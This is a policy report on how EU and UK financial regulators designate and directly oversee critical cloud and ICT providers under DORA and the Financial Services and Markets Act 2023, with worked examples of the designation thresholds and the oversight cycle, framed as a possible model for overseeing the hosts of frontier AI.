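# Direct oversight of cloud providers as critical third parties in finance, and whether it could work for the hosts of frontier AI

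## Why financial regulators went beyond banks to their cloud providers

Banks, insurers and other financial firms run much of their business on computers rented from a few cloud companies. For years, regulators dealt with those companies only through the firms that hired them. That changed with the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*, 2022), and the United Kingdom's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which let financial regulators deal directly with suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial system. EU law calls such a supplier a critical ICT (information and communication technology) third-party provider, or CTPP, and UK law calls it a critical third party, or CTP. Both laws concern operational resilience, the ability to prevent, withstand and recover from disruption to important services. Some of the same cloud companies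 also host the most capable AI models, so the two regimes could be a template for a different problem, in which a host's failure to take security measures would hurt mainly other people.

### What a cloud provider does for a bank

A cloud provider rents out the computers and software in its data centres over a network. The few companies that do this on a very large scale, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. A bank can rent finished software such as email, a platform on which it builds its own programs, or plain servers and storage. Finished software is the most common. The US Treasury's *Treasury Cloud Report* cites one survey that put its adoption in banking at around 91 per cent. In a 2021 survey by the American Bankers Association, 43 per cent of banks with cloud deployments used platforms. In the same survey, 29 per cent of respondents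 rented servers, and they expected that share to reach 52 per cent within two years.

The division of work between a cloud provider and its customer is clearest with rented servers. Suppose a bank moves its payments system onto them. The provider guards the building, keeps the power and cooling running, replaces broken machines and maintains the software that divides one physical computer among many customers. It also runs shared services that everything else depends on, such as the login service. The bank installs and updates the operating system, writes the payments program, decides which employees can access account data, and turns on the logs needed to detect an intruder. It also decides whether to pay for a second copy of the system in another region. The bank is at fault if a thief gets in through an operating system that it didn't update, and the provider is at fault if its login service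 fails. If a whole region fails and the bank had no copy elsewhere, both contributed to the outage.

The industry calls this division of labour the shared responsibility model. Under the version AWS describes to British banks, AWS runs some controls, such as data-centre security, and customers run others, such as event logging. The split depends on the service. A provider of finished software also manages the program, leaving the bank responsible for its own data, settings and user accounts.

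A bank cannot inspect its cloud provider's systems, and the provider knows little about what its customers are doing, yet the arrangement works only if both do their part. The US Treasury found that most publicly reported cloud incidents resulted from choices made by customers. According to prosecutors, the person behind a large breach in 2019 scanned AWS customers for common configuration mistakes, found 30 similar ones, and used them to steal data and install software for mining cryptocurrency. This evidence gives a regulator who wants safer cloud banking good reason to start with the banks.

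### Supervision through the customer

Regulators started with indirect oversight, which means regulating a supplier only through duties placed on its regulated customers. In the UK, the main text is the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Outsourcing and third party risk management* (2021), addressed to the banks and insurers it supervises. It defines outsourcing as an arrangement in which a supplier performs a process, service or activity that the firm would otherwise perform itself. Before signing, a firm must judge how much the arrangement matters to its safety and soundness, assess the risks and examine the supplier. The contract must cover data security, subcontractors, the firm's rights to access, audit and information, and how the firm would carry on or leave the arrangement if the service failed. Firms had until 31 March 2022 to comply.

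DORA contains a stricter version of the same approach, alongside the new powers over suppliers. Regulated firms such as banks, insurers, fund managers and payment companies, which the law calls "financial entities", must keep a register of all their ICT contracts and show it to their supervisor on request. Before signing a contract, a firm must assess whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already depends on that supplier for other important work. For services that support critical or important functions, the contract must give the firm and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. The firm must also have a tested exit plan, and the contract must require the supplier to keep the service running for a transition period while the firm moves away.

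In the case of the payments system, a supervisor who doubts the resilience of the provider's login service asks the bank about it, and the bank asks the provider. The provider has to answer only as far as its contract with the bank requires. If the answer is poor, the supervisor can penalise the bank or, ultimately, press it to leave the provider.

A bank's threat to leave its cloud provider is weaker than it looks because switching is difficult. Nearly all the institutions the US Treasury interviewed said that moving a complex service to another provider was not technically feasible as a remedy for a short disruption. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, notes that the market is highly concentrated and that many providers build on proprietary technology. Software written for one provider's tools may need rewriting for another's.

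### Where it fell short

Banks themselves could complain that they had too little bargaining power. A hyperscaler sells standard services to thousands of customers and has little need to rewrite its terms for one of them. The US Treasury's *New Treasury Report Assesses Opportunities, Challenges Facing Financial Sector Cloud-Based Technology Adoption* (2023) warned that the small number of providers may give them outsized bargaining power, especially over smaller institutions. DORA notes that financial entities often had trouble enforcing access and audit rights even when their contracts included them. In July 2021 Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, complained about providers' secrecy over their resilience standards and how those standards were tested, saying "It's not consistent with our objectives" (quoted in The Independent's *Bank calls for crackdown on cloud computing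 risks and 'secrecy'*).

Several providers told the US Treasury that repeated physical audits of data centres add little assurance and are hard to accommodate when many customers share the building. Banks that were early adopters or prominent customers were more satisfied than the rest, and many people in the industry thought the big American providers were improving.

Banks can also audit their cloud providers jointly. Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the Banque de France, said that financial entities have little leverage over a few unavoidable suppliers. But Beau (2026), in *Cybersécurité*, also pointed to the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which several large German institutions set up to audit the main providers.

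Legislation can also give customers some of the leverage they lack, by making certain contract terms compulsory for every buyer. At a conference session summarised in Eurofi's *Cyber-resilience* (2025), a speaker from a major cloud provider said the firm had updated all its contracts in early 2024 to reflect DORA's required terms. Unequal bargaining power is a real problem, but on its own it is a modest argument for regulating providers directly, because better rules for customers can partly fix it.

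A bank knows its own contracts, but it has no way of knowing how many competitors rely on the same supplier, let alone the same data centre or login service. Some institutions told the US Treasury that they did not know how many data centres they themselves relied on until an incident occurred. A bank may also depend on a provider indirectly, for example by buying accounting software from a small company that rents its servers from the hyperscaler the bank already uses. Beau adds that firms that hand over an activity for long enough can lose the skill to judge whether someone else is doing it well.

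Measuring the financial sector's total dependence on a cloud provider requires someone who can look across firms. In the UK, more than 65 per cent of firms used the same four providers for cloud infrastructure in 2020, according to HM Treasury's *Critical third parties to the finance sector* (2022). The figure shows how concentrated the market was, but not how many of those firms would have stopped working if one of the four had failed, since a firm may rent servers for something trivial. Registers of contracts help a supervisor assess this dependence. They count as indirect oversight because banks fill them in, and they don't cover how the provider runs its own systems.

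The most serious difficulty is that no bank compensates others for the harm an outage does to them, and this harm can arise even when every bank chooses sensibly. Suppose a hundred banks each run their own servers, which fail independently on one day in a hundred. On an average day, one bank is down and customers can use another. Then all hundred move to a single provider that fails on one day in a thousand. Each bank is now ten times more reliable, but about once in three years all hundred stop on the same day, which would almost never have happened with separate servers.

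Suppose a safeguard against a cloud outage would cost one bank £10 million a year. It would reduce the bank's expected losses by £6 million a year and save other firms and the public another £20 million. A board that considers only the bank's own accounts will reject the safeguard, even though the total benefit of £26 million far exceeds the cost. The cloud provider also has too little incentive to prevent losses that fall on others. It may owe its customers compensation when a service falls below the agreed level, but it owes nothing to a shop that can't take card payments during the outage.

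HM Treasury said that no single firm can manage the risk that arises when one third party provides critical services to many firms at once, particularly if nobody can quickly restore or replace those services. The European Union's legislators said that a local incident could spread from any of about 22,000 financial entities to the rest of the system, set off a rush to withdraw money and weaken confidence in markets.

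HM Treasury's 2022 statement cites no financial crisis caused by a cloud failure. It relies on the concentration figure, warnings about attacks through supply chains, and the reasoning above. Later events are consistent with the concern but don't prove it. Beau cites a fourteen-hour AWS outage in 2025 that halted a good part of online commerce, and a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that disabled 8.5 million computers in July 2024, but neither brought down a financial system. A speaker at the Eurofi session reported data from BaFin, the German financial regulator, suggesting that about two-thirds of payment incidents in 2024 began at service providers rather than at banks. That count includes service providers of every kind, so it is better evidence for supervising suppliers in general than for singling out hyperscalers.

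However, cloud services may well have made individual banks safer. The Bank of England accepted that the cloud could sometimes be more reliable than a bank's own servers, according to Sharecast's *BoE warns of crackdown on cloud service providers to financial sector* (2021). Most institutions in the American interviews thought that cloud security matched or exceeded their own. Pushing banks back onto their own machines could therefore have reduced resilience overall.

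Regulators could also have capped how much work financial firms place with one supplier. The EU considered strict caps but decided against them for the time being, on the grounds that they could hinder business and restrict freedom of contract. Direct oversight does not make the market less concentrated. The argument for it is that if banks are going to stay with the same few providers, and no bank has reason to pay for the safety of all, someone with a view of the whole system must be able to ask those providers to do more.

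### How the two regimes came about

The British regime began with the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. It had monitored reliance on outside suppliers since 2017 and on cloud providers in particular since 2018, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024). In 2019 a parliamentary committee reported on IT failures at financial firms. Financial institutions then accelerated their plans to use the cloud from the start of 2020, according to the Bank of England's *Supervisory expectations in relation to material outsourcing to the public cloud* (2021), which was addressed to the heads of clearing houses.

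In mid-2021 the Committee concluded that growing reliance on a small number of providers could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators gained more direct oversight of those providers' resilience. It also noted in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2021) that there are limits to what financial regulators can do alone, without a framework that covers all sectors and, where appropriate, cooperation across borders. *Insurance Journal* (2021) reported that in October the Committee called for a power to designate some third parties as critical and hold them to resilience standards, part of which would need new legislation.

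HM Treasury published its proposal in June 2022, and Parliament granted the powers in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The regulators consulted on detailed rules from December 2023 and issued the final version in November 2024. The rules came into force on 1 January 2025, but they apply only to companies that the Treasury has designated, so they bound no one until the first designations took effect on 13 July 2026.

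The EU also came to oversee cloud providers directly, through an effort to harmonise its rules. Its member states had different rules on computer failures in finance, and cross-border firms had to follow all of them. In April 2019 the three European Supervisory Authorities (for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets) jointly asked for a common approach. The banking authority issued guidelines on outsourcing that year, and the securities authority issued guidelines on cloud outsourcing in 2021. Both again applied to the financial firms that buy cloud services, and DORA says they did not sufficiently address a whole sector's dependence on a few suppliers. The European Parliament and the Council adopted DORA on 14 December 2022, and it has applied since 17 January 2025.

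According to DORA's preamble, the oversight framework covers cloud providers because the EU has no digital oversight authority that works across sectors. Financial regulators in both London and Brussels therefore took on the hyperscalers partly because no other authority was responsible for overseeing them. The EU's legislators considered the framework suitable only for digital resilience in finance and warned against treating it as a new model for supervising other financial activities.

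### What direct oversight is, and what it leaves with the bank

Direct oversight gives a regulator powers over the supplier itself, without requiring the supplier to be licensed as a financial firm. The regulator can question the supplier directly instead of relying on a bank's contract with it. These powers begin when an authority designates the supplier as critical, and their extent differs between the two regimes.

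Designation as a CTP gives regulators narrower oversight than a licence does. A bank needs authorisation before it may take deposits, and its supervisor then watches the entire firm, including whether it has enough capital to absorb losses. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which shares oversight of CTPs with the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority, states in *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) that designation "is not the same as authorisation by the regulators". Oversight covers only the resilience of the services that a CTP provides to UK financial firms, not what it sells to a hospital or an AI developer.

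Direct oversight differs from product certification. Under the American government's FedRAMP certification programme, officials check an individual cloud service against standard security requirements and authorise it, and other federal agencies can reuse that assessment when they buy. The provider must keep monitoring the service and reporting incidents, and buyers can take the authorisation as evidence that someone has examined the service. The UK regime's rules are also mainly about particular services, but HM Treasury designates the company as a legal entity. It does this because a failure could threaten the financial system, so banks cannot treat designation as a mark of quality.

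Direct oversight puts duties on the supplier and leaves unchanged those that outsourcing rules put on the bank. HM Treasury promised in 2022 that the new framework would complement firms' individual responsibilities, not replace them. The FCA repeated this when the first designations were announced, saying that firms still have to examine their suppliers, manage the risk and plan for failure. In the EU, a financial entity remains fully responsible "at all times" for meeting its obligations, whoever runs its computer systems. In July 2025, six months after DORA began to apply, the ECB published a guide on what it expects of banks that outsource to the cloud.

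At the Eurofi session, the speaker from the cloud provider said that less mature financial firms still try to shift all responsibility for compliance onto their suppliers and expect them to guarantee it. Neither regime allows this. If a designated provider's failure stops the payments system, the bank must still explain to its own supervisor why it had no second copy running elsewhere.

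## How a provider comes to be designated as critical

Direct oversight applies only to suppliers that an authority has designated as critical. In both laws, "critical" refers to dependence, meaning how badly the financial system would suffer if the supplier stopped working. Neither law sets a threshold for the supplier's revenue or workforce, or requires any sign that the supplier is likely to fail.

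Risk is usually the product of the probability of a failure and the loss it would cause, but designation depends only on the loss. A supplier qualifies if enough of the financial sector relies on it, however good or bad its record. The UK Treasury told Parliament in a letter about its first designations that designation "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a supplier's services (quoted by the law firm HSF Kramer, 2026). Leaving probability out at this stage is also practical, because regulators can hardly judge how reliable a provider is before they have the power to examine it.

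### The EU's criteria and thresholds

Article 31 of DORA, in the text on the EU's law database EUR-Lex, bases designation on four criteria:

- **Systemic impact:** how far a large-scale failure of the provider would disrupt financial services, given the number of financial entities it serves and the value of their assets.
- **Importance of the customers:** how many systemically important institutions rely on the provider, and how far other firms depend on those institutions in turn.
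- **Reliance for critical or important functions:** whether customers use the provider for work whose disruption would materially harm their finances or the continuity of their services.
- **Substitutability:** how hard the provider would be to replace, because there are few alternatives or because moving data and software would be costly, slow or risky.

A provider's market share counts only toward the substitutability criterion, as evidence of how few alternatives its customers have. If a provider belongs to a corporate group, the criteria apply to the whole group's services, so a hyperscaler cannot escape designation by spreading its contracts among subsidiaries.

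The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) turns these criteria into a two-step test. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) first apply numerical thresholds to narrow a large number of suppliers to a shortlist, then examine each shortlisted supplier in more depth.

The first thresholds concern the provider's share of the market. In at least one category of financial entity, such as banks, insurers or payment institutions, the provider must serve at least 10 per cent of all EU firms in that category, and those customers must hold at least 10 per cent of its total assets. Only services that support critical or important functions count. The thresholds therefore exclude a provider that serves only very small firms or a single very large one.

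The next thresholds concern the importance of the provider's customers. Among banks, the provider must serve at least one global systemically important institution (G-SII), whose failure would matter worldwide, or three "other" systemically important institutions (O-SIIs), whose failure would matter within the EU or one of its member states. One O-SII is enough if it scores above 3,000 on the scale that supervisors use to identify such banks. Among other firms, the provider must serve at least one clearing house, securities depository, trading venue or trade repository that supervisors have identified as systemic, or three systemic firms of other kinds. The regulation requires a provider to meet the thresholds for both banks and other firms, so as written it prevents the ESAs from designating a provider whose customers are all banks, however many depend on it.

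A provider meets the substitutability threshold if, in any one category of firms, at least 10 per cent have no alternative provider with enough capacity, or at least 10 per cent would find it highly difficult to move the service elsewhere. The percentage is of all firms in the category, not of the provider's customers. A provider that serves 12 per cent of banks therefore meets the threshold among banks only if one of these conditions applies to at least five in six of its bank customers.

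Customers' reliance on a provider for critical functions has no separate threshold, because the other calculations already exclude services that support less important work. The ESAs consider it in the second step, when they assess whether the service is truly critical to what the customers do. They also consider how severely a sudden stop would affect those customers, how interdependent the customers are, whether real alternatives exist, and whether the provider depends on the same subcontractors for several important services. The regulation sets no weights or minimum score for these factors, so the ESAs have wide discretion over providers that pass the first step. They cannot use that discretion to designate a provider that fails it.

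### From registers of information to a decision

The main evidence comes from the registers of information in which financial entities record their ICT contracts. Each year, national supervisors send this information in aggregated form to the Oversight Forum, a committee that includes the heads of the ESAs and a senior supervisor from each member state. The Forum assesses how much the sector depends on each provider and recommends designations to the ESAs.

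Designation therefore depends on customers' judgements, because each bank decides which of its own functions are critical or important. If many banks label more functions this way out of caution, their suppliers move closer to the 10 per cent thresholds. The ESAs may also use any other data they hold, which gives them some check on the registers.

One of the three ESAs becomes the provider's Lead Overseer, depending on which kind of customer holds the most assets in total. If the provider's bank customers together hold more assets than its insurance or securities customers, the European Banking Authority (EBA) takes the role.

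The Lead Overseer tells the provider the result of the assessment, and the provider has six weeks to reply with a reasoned statement. The Lead Overseer may then ask for more information, which the provider must supply within 30 days. If the ESAs designate the provider, they notify it and give the date on which oversight will begin, which must be within a month of the notice. The provider must tell its financial customers about the designation. The ESAs publish the list of designated providers and update it every year.

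Four groups of suppliers are exempt:

- financial entities that provide ICT services to other financial entities;
- companies that serve only other members of their own corporate group;
- suppliers that work in a single member state for financial entities active only in that state;
- suppliers already under oversight frameworks that support the work of the EU's central banks, which includes keeping payment systems running smoothly.

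A supplier that is not on the list can also apply to join it by sending a reasoned application to one of the ESAs, which together must decide within six months. The application rules, in a copy published by Springlex (2025), require details of the applicant's financial customers and a self-assessment. A supplier might apply to reduce the risk of conflicting demands from several countries. Under DORA, once the Lead Overseer has adopted its annual plan for a designated provider, national authorities may take measures concerning that provider only with the Lead Overseer's agreement.

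### The British test

The UK has no numerical thresholds. Under section 312L of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, which Parliament added in 2023, the Treasury may designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how much the services matter to activities that are essential to the UK economy or to financial stability and confidence. It must also consider the number and type of financial firms that use the services.

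The test covers services of any kind, whereas DORA's covers only ICT. A supplier with a single financial customer can also meet it. If one clearing house settled most of a market's trades and relied on one software company, the Treasury could designate that company, even though it would serve far fewer than 10 per cent of the firms in any category. The Bank of England is the only candidate the Act excludes by name.

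HM Treasury designates critical providers, generally on a recommendation from the financial regulators, though it can act without one. If it sees merit in the recommendation, it writes to the provider and invites formal representations, usually allowing three months. It must also consult the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA, and it may consult other departments and regulators. It expects to decide within another three months.

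The decision letter to the supplier lists which of its services the Treasury considers material. The Treasury then designates the supplier by regulations, which neither House of Parliament debates or approves. The regulators review the material services periodically, and the list can change while the supplier remains designated.

The regulators also review whether each designated company still meets the test. If they recommend removal, the Treasury follows much the same procedure as for designation, and it may move faster when everyone agrees. Article 31 of DORA provides for a yearly update of the list but has no separate procedure for removal.

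British regulators have had no permanent equivalent of the EU's registers. According to HSF Kramer, new rules on reporting incidents and third-party arrangements take effect on 18 March 2027 and should help the regulators identify further candidates for designation.

### One provider under both tests

Suppose a company, Ledgerline, rents out the software on which banks keep their customers' accounts, and its customers treat this as a critical function. Suppose also that the EU has 5,000 banks with combined assets of €40 trillion. Ledgerline serves 600 of them, mostly small, along with one systemically important clearing house. It then wins a contract with a global bank with €1.5 trillion in assets. The table applies the EU's thresholds before and after that contract.

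| Threshold | Before the contract | After the contract |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of banks | 600 of 5,000 (12%) | 601 of 5,000 (12%) |
| At least 10% of bank assets | €3tn of €40tn (7.5%) | €4.5tn of €40tn (11.25%) |
| One G-SII, three O-SIIs or one high-scoring O-SII | Three O-SIIs | Three O-SIIs and one G-SII |
| One systemic market infrastructure or three other systemic non-banks | One clearing house | One clearing house |
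| At least 10% of banks with no alternative, or for which moving is highly difficult | 520 of 5,000 (10.4%) | 521 of 5,000 (10.4%) |
| Result | Fails on assets | Goes on to the second step |

Ledgerline moves onto the shortlist because more of the banking system now depends on it. Its software is no more likely to fail than before the contract, and the company may have hired nobody. It could also drop off the shortlist without losing a customer. If a rival made switching easier, so that only 450 banks found it highly difficult, the last figure would fall to 9 per cent. Ledgerline would then fail the first step, even though those 450 banks are three-quarters of its bank customers.

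If Ledgerline passes the second step as well, the Lead Overseer notifies it. If the notice were dated 1 September, Ledgerline would have until 13 October to reply.

In the UK, suppose that Ledgerline serves 25 banks and payment firms through which six million people receive their wages. The Treasury would consider whether paying wages is essential to the economy, how much the 25 firms rely on Ledgerline to do it, and whether a failure at the end of the month could shake confidence in the financial system. It would not calculate a share. It could reasonably conclude that such a failure would shake confidence. If 250 firms used Ledgerline only to record staff training, the Treasury would have no good reason to designate it, even though it would have ten times as many customers.

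The British test can therefore catch Ledgerline before the global bank signs, when the EU's thresholds would still exclude it. That flexibility also makes the British test less predictable. A company that knows its customers well can roughly estimate where it stands under the EU's thresholds, but it has no similar way to calculate the Treasury's judgment.

### Who the authorities have designated

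The ESAs' first list, published on 18 November 2025, named 19 CTPPs. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes their services as ranging from core infrastructure to business and data services. The list includes the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group, the telecoms operator Orange and the outsourcing company Tata Consultancy Services, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector*. The EU's count was still 19 when HSF Kramer compared the two regimes in July 2026.

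The first four companies the UK designated as critical were all cloud providers. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names them as Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. Their designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The Treasury told Parliament that these were the largest cloud providers to the UK financial sector, and that its work had included identifying the most relevant legal entity within each group (an Irish company, in Microsoft's case).

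The House of Commons Treasury Committee had been pressing for designations for some time. In January 2026 it said the Treasury must designate the major cloud and AI providers. The Treasury replied in April that it expected to make its first decisions by the end of the year.

On 17 November 2026 the Treasury announced five more designations, of entities belonging to Bloomberg, BlackRock, Broadridge, Bottomline and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None is a hyperscaler. Form3, which supplies payments technology, runs its services across several cloud providers so that payments can continue if one of them fails. Its designation illustrates that the test has little to do with how likely a provider is to fail. A company can take unusual care over outages and still be critical, because its customers would be in trouble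 if that care failed.

The UK has now designated nine providers. The Treasury expects the number to remain small, although the law sets no limit. The EU has designated 19, but the difference is weak evidence that British finance depends on fewer suppliers, because the EU assessed all its suppliers in one round, while the UK is designating them in batches and has more freedom to leave a supplier out.

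### Aladdin, hidden subcontractors and CrowdStrike

BlackRock is best known for investing other people's money, but it also sells Aladdin, a software platform that other financial institutions use to manage their investments. When BlackRock responded to the designation, it cited its more than 20 years of providing this technology. Oversight covers only a CTP's systemic services, such as certain technology platforms. The money BlackRock manages for its own clients is therefore irrelevant, and a much smaller software company with the same customers would present the same problem.

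DORA might treat Aladdin differently, because it exempts financial entities that provide ICT services to other financial entities. Whether the exemption applied would depend on which BlackRock company supplied the software and whether EU law counted that company as a financial entity. The exemption makes sense if financial supervisors already watch the supplier closely. But a supervisor who protects a fund manager's investors may pay less attention to how rival firms would be affected if the manager's software stopped working.

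A subcontractor can matter just as much even if it has no financial customers of its own. Suppose three companies each sell payments software to a different 6 per cent of the EU's banks, and all three products use login software from the same small firm. None of the three companies reaches the 10 per cent threshold, but if the login software fails, 18 per cent of banks lose their payments systems.

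DORA can in principle deal with this case. Its criterion on reliance covers services that reach financial entities through subcontractors, and the preamble to the European Commission's regulation says that the ESAs should assess subcontractors and designate them where appropriate. However, the formula for the 10 per cent shares does not specify whether indirect customers count. The ESAs also have to find the login firm, and a bank may not know that the firm exists.

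The UK's position is weaker. Section 312L applies to a person who provides services to at least one financial firm, and the Treasury must consider a failure of those services in particular. On a strict reading, the Treasury could not designate a login firm that sold only to software companies.

Both regimes could cover CrowdStrike, the security company behind the faulty update of July 2024, even though it is not a cloud host. Its software runs on its customers' own machines, and the company updates it frequently. DORA's definition of ICT services includes digital services supplied on an ongoing basis, and the British test is not limited to technology.

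To judge whether CrowdStrike meets the EU's thresholds, the ESAs would need to know what share of banks or insurers use its software for critical functions, and how much those firms hold in assets. The number of computers that the update disabled is little evidence of either. Even if these shares were high, substitutability could be an obstacle, because other companies sell security software, and a bank with several months to switch may find it much easier than moving its payments system to another cloud. The thresholds could therefore exclude a supplier that firms can replace over a year, even though a bad update from it can stop much of the financial sector before banks have time to switch.

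The Treasury has more discretion here, because the British test does not make substitutability a separate condition. It could designate CrowdStrike if it thought that another faulty update could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. CrowdStrike is not among the nine companies it has chosen so far.

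## What EU overseers can demand and enforce

Once the ESAs have designated a provider under DORA, EU overseers can require it to hand over documents, answer questions and let inspectors into its buildings. They can recommend changes to how it runs its services but cannot order them. If the provider refuses, the overseers can publish the refusal, and national supervisors can restrict what banks and other financial firms buy from it.

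### The Lead Overseer and its staff

Any of the three ESAs can be a Lead Overseer, but the EBA leads for all 19 designated providers, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). This is probably because the choice depends on customers' assets, and banks have very large balance sheets. The law counts a customer's entire balance sheet, however little the customer spends with the provider. The EBA even leads for Bloomberg and for LSEG Data and Risk, a market-data company that might seem better suited to the securities authority.

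The choice of authority affects the legal decisions more than the daily work. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) have pooled their staff in a single directorate, which began operating in October 2024, according to their *Guide on oversight activities* (2025). Each provider has its own joint examination team, drawn from the ESAs and the authorities that supervise its financial customers. The authority that enforces the EU's general cybersecurity rules against the provider may also send staff, as may one authority from the member state where the provider has its seat. Before using its powers, the Lead Overseer must consult the Oversight Forum, which also recommends designations.

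Providers pay for this oversight through fees proportional to their turnover. The fees must cover the Lead Overseer's necessary spending, including the cost of the examination teams. The ESAs had set up the teams by the end of 2025 and prepared to collect fees from 2026.

### What the Lead Overseer assesses

The Lead Overseer must judge whether a provider has sound and effective arrangements for managing the risk that its ICT services pose to financial firms. Under Article 33 of DORA, in the text on EUR-Lex, the assessment covers:

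- the security, availability, continuity and quality of the services, and the protection of customers' data;
- the physical security of premises and data centres;
- risk management, including plans for keeping services running and for recovering from a failure;
- governance, meaning who in the company answers for what;
- incident handling, including how the provider detects and resolves cyber-attacks and how promptly it tells financial customers about them;
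- portability, meaning whether customers can move their data and software elsewhere when they end a contract;
- tests and audits of the provider's systems;
- the provider's use of national and international standards.

The Lead Overseer can demand information about any company to which the provider has outsourced work, and it can make recommendations about subcontracts the provider is planning. These powers come from articles other than Article 33, which does not list subcontracting separately. They could let the Lead Overseer learn about the kind of small login firm that the designation test can miss, as long as a designated provider uses that firm.

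The assessment focuses on services that support critical or important functions at financial firms, and covers other services to those firms where necessary. Services to other customers, such as hospitals and retailers, are outside its scope. This restriction limits the purpose of an inspection more than the equipment inspectors can examine, because they may examine any system that contributes to services for financial firms, and cloud providers often serve banks and hospitals from the same building.

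### One year of oversight

Suppose Ledgerline, the company that rents account-keeping software to banks, is now a CTPP. The overseers suspect that losing a data centre would take down its login service and lock bank staff out of customers' accounts.

The cycle starts with an annual risk assessment, which draws on earlier examinations, incident reports, information about current threats and national supervisors' findings at Ledgerline's customers. The result determines how closely the overseers will examine the company that year. They then draft an oversight plan with the year's objectives and main actions, and send it to Ledgerline. The company has 15 calendar days to show how the planned work could affect its customers outside finance and to suggest ways to limit the effect.

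Much of the work is routine monitoring. The examination team meets Ledgerline's managers and technical staff and regularly collects documents such as organisation charts, ICT budgets, security test reports and audited accounts. If an outage or a new threat raises a question the plan did not cover, the team can send a request for information.

Requests come in two forms. Ledgerline may decline to answer a "simple request", but any answer it gives must not be incorrect or misleading. It must answer a request "by decision" in full and by a deadline, though it can challenge the decision before the ESAs' Board of Appeal and ask the EU's Court of Justice to review it.

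If the answers leave doubts about the login service, the Lead Overseer can open a general investigation. The team may examine and copy records, summon Ledgerline's representatives to explain them, and request records of telephone and data traffic. It may also interview anyone else who agrees to talk. An investigation can cover one problem at one company or compare how several providers handle the same risk.

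An inspection is more intrusive, because the team can enter Ledgerline's offices and data centres and seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection requires. It must normally give reasonable notice, but it can arrive unannounced in an emergency or if a warning would defeat the purpose. The overseers may take account of Ledgerline's existing certificates and audit reports, which could spare it some of the repeated checks that cloud providers complained about to the US Treasury.

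Suppose the inspectors find that Ledgerline's backup login service reads from the same database as the main one, so a single fault would stop both. They finish the inspection on 30 June and give Ledgerline their report to check for factual errors. At a closing meeting, the two sides discuss the main findings and how long a repair might take. The Lead Overseer has three months from the end of the inspection, until 30 September, to adopt recommendations. It must first give Ledgerline 30 days to submit evidence of how the recommendations would affect customers outside finance.

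A recommendation can be quite specific, covering software updates, encryption, the terms on which the provider sells its services, or a planned subcontract. The overseers can also state the result they want and let the company decide how to achieve it. In this case they might recommend that the backup service run from a separate database within a year. The guide suggests three to six months for simpler repairs and up to one or two years for complex ones.

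If Ledgerline receives the recommendation on 30 September, it has 60 days, until 29 November, to say that it intends to follow it or explain why it will not. This is known as a "comply or explain" rule. If Ledgerline agrees, the overseers ask for a remediation plan and then for progress reports, and they close the matter when they are satisfied with the repair. They can also close it if Ledgerline declines and they accept its explanation.

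### What is binding

Most of the steps in this cycle oblige the provider to do something. Making the recommended change is the main exception.

| What the overseers ask for | Is the provider obliged to do it? | What can follow if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| An answer to a simple request | No, but an answer must not mislead | No penalty for silence |
| Information requested by decision | Yes | Daily penalty |
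| Cooperation with an investigation or inspection in the EU | Yes | Daily penalty; for opposing an inspection, supervisors may also make customers end their contracts |
| A report on what it has done about a recommendation | Yes | Daily penalty |
| A reply to a recommendation within 60 days | Yes | Publication |
| The recommended change itself | No | Publication if its explanation is insufficient; restrictions on customers as a last resort |

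The difference comes from the wording of Article 35, which gives the Lead Overseer four powers: to request information, to investigate and inspect, to require follow-up reports, and to issue recommendations. The paragraph on penalties refers only to the first three. The European Supervisory Authorities' guide accordingly describes recommendations as "non-binding". Ledgerline would risk a penalty for hiding the test that revealed the shared database, but not for openly refusing to replace the database.

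A provider owes no penalty for ignoring even the strictest recommendation in the law, which is to refrain from a particular subcontract. The Lead Overseer may issue this recommendation only if the subcontractor is outside the EU, the work concerns critical or important functions, and the arrangement poses "a clear and serious risk" to financial stability or to financial firms.

Follow-up reports do little to close the gap. The overseers can penalise Ledgerline for failing to report on its progress, but if it has made none, it can meet the obligation by saying so. Article 42 provides for publication when a provider fails to reply or gives an insufficient explanation but, on its wording, not when a provider promises a repair and then puts it off for years. The overseers would, however, see the delay in the progress reports and pass these on to the national authorities, which could still act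 through the provider's customers.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the final decision with the provider, which knows its own systems better than a visiting team does. A change made for banks may also alter a service that hospitals and shops use, so a financial regulator that could issue binding orders about shared infrastructure would be making decisions for many people outside its remit. Under DORA, the Lead Overseer must minimise the risk of disruption to customers outside finance, and the comment periods on the draft plan and the draft recommendation exist for the same reason.

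Others bear most of the losses from a provider's outage, which is the reason for overseeing providers directly and also the basis of the case against comply or explain. The approach works well if the provider has overlooked a weakness or would be embarrassed to defend its position in writing, but less well if it understands the weakness and has decided that fixing it costs too much.

### How large a penalty can be

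If a provider withholds information that the overseers have demanded by decision, the Lead Overseer must wait at least 30 calendar days after notifying the provider of what it has to do before imposing a penalty. The provider also has the right to see the file and respond to the findings. If it still does not comply, DORA requires the Lead Overseer to impose a penalty but lets it set the amount, up to a ceiling.

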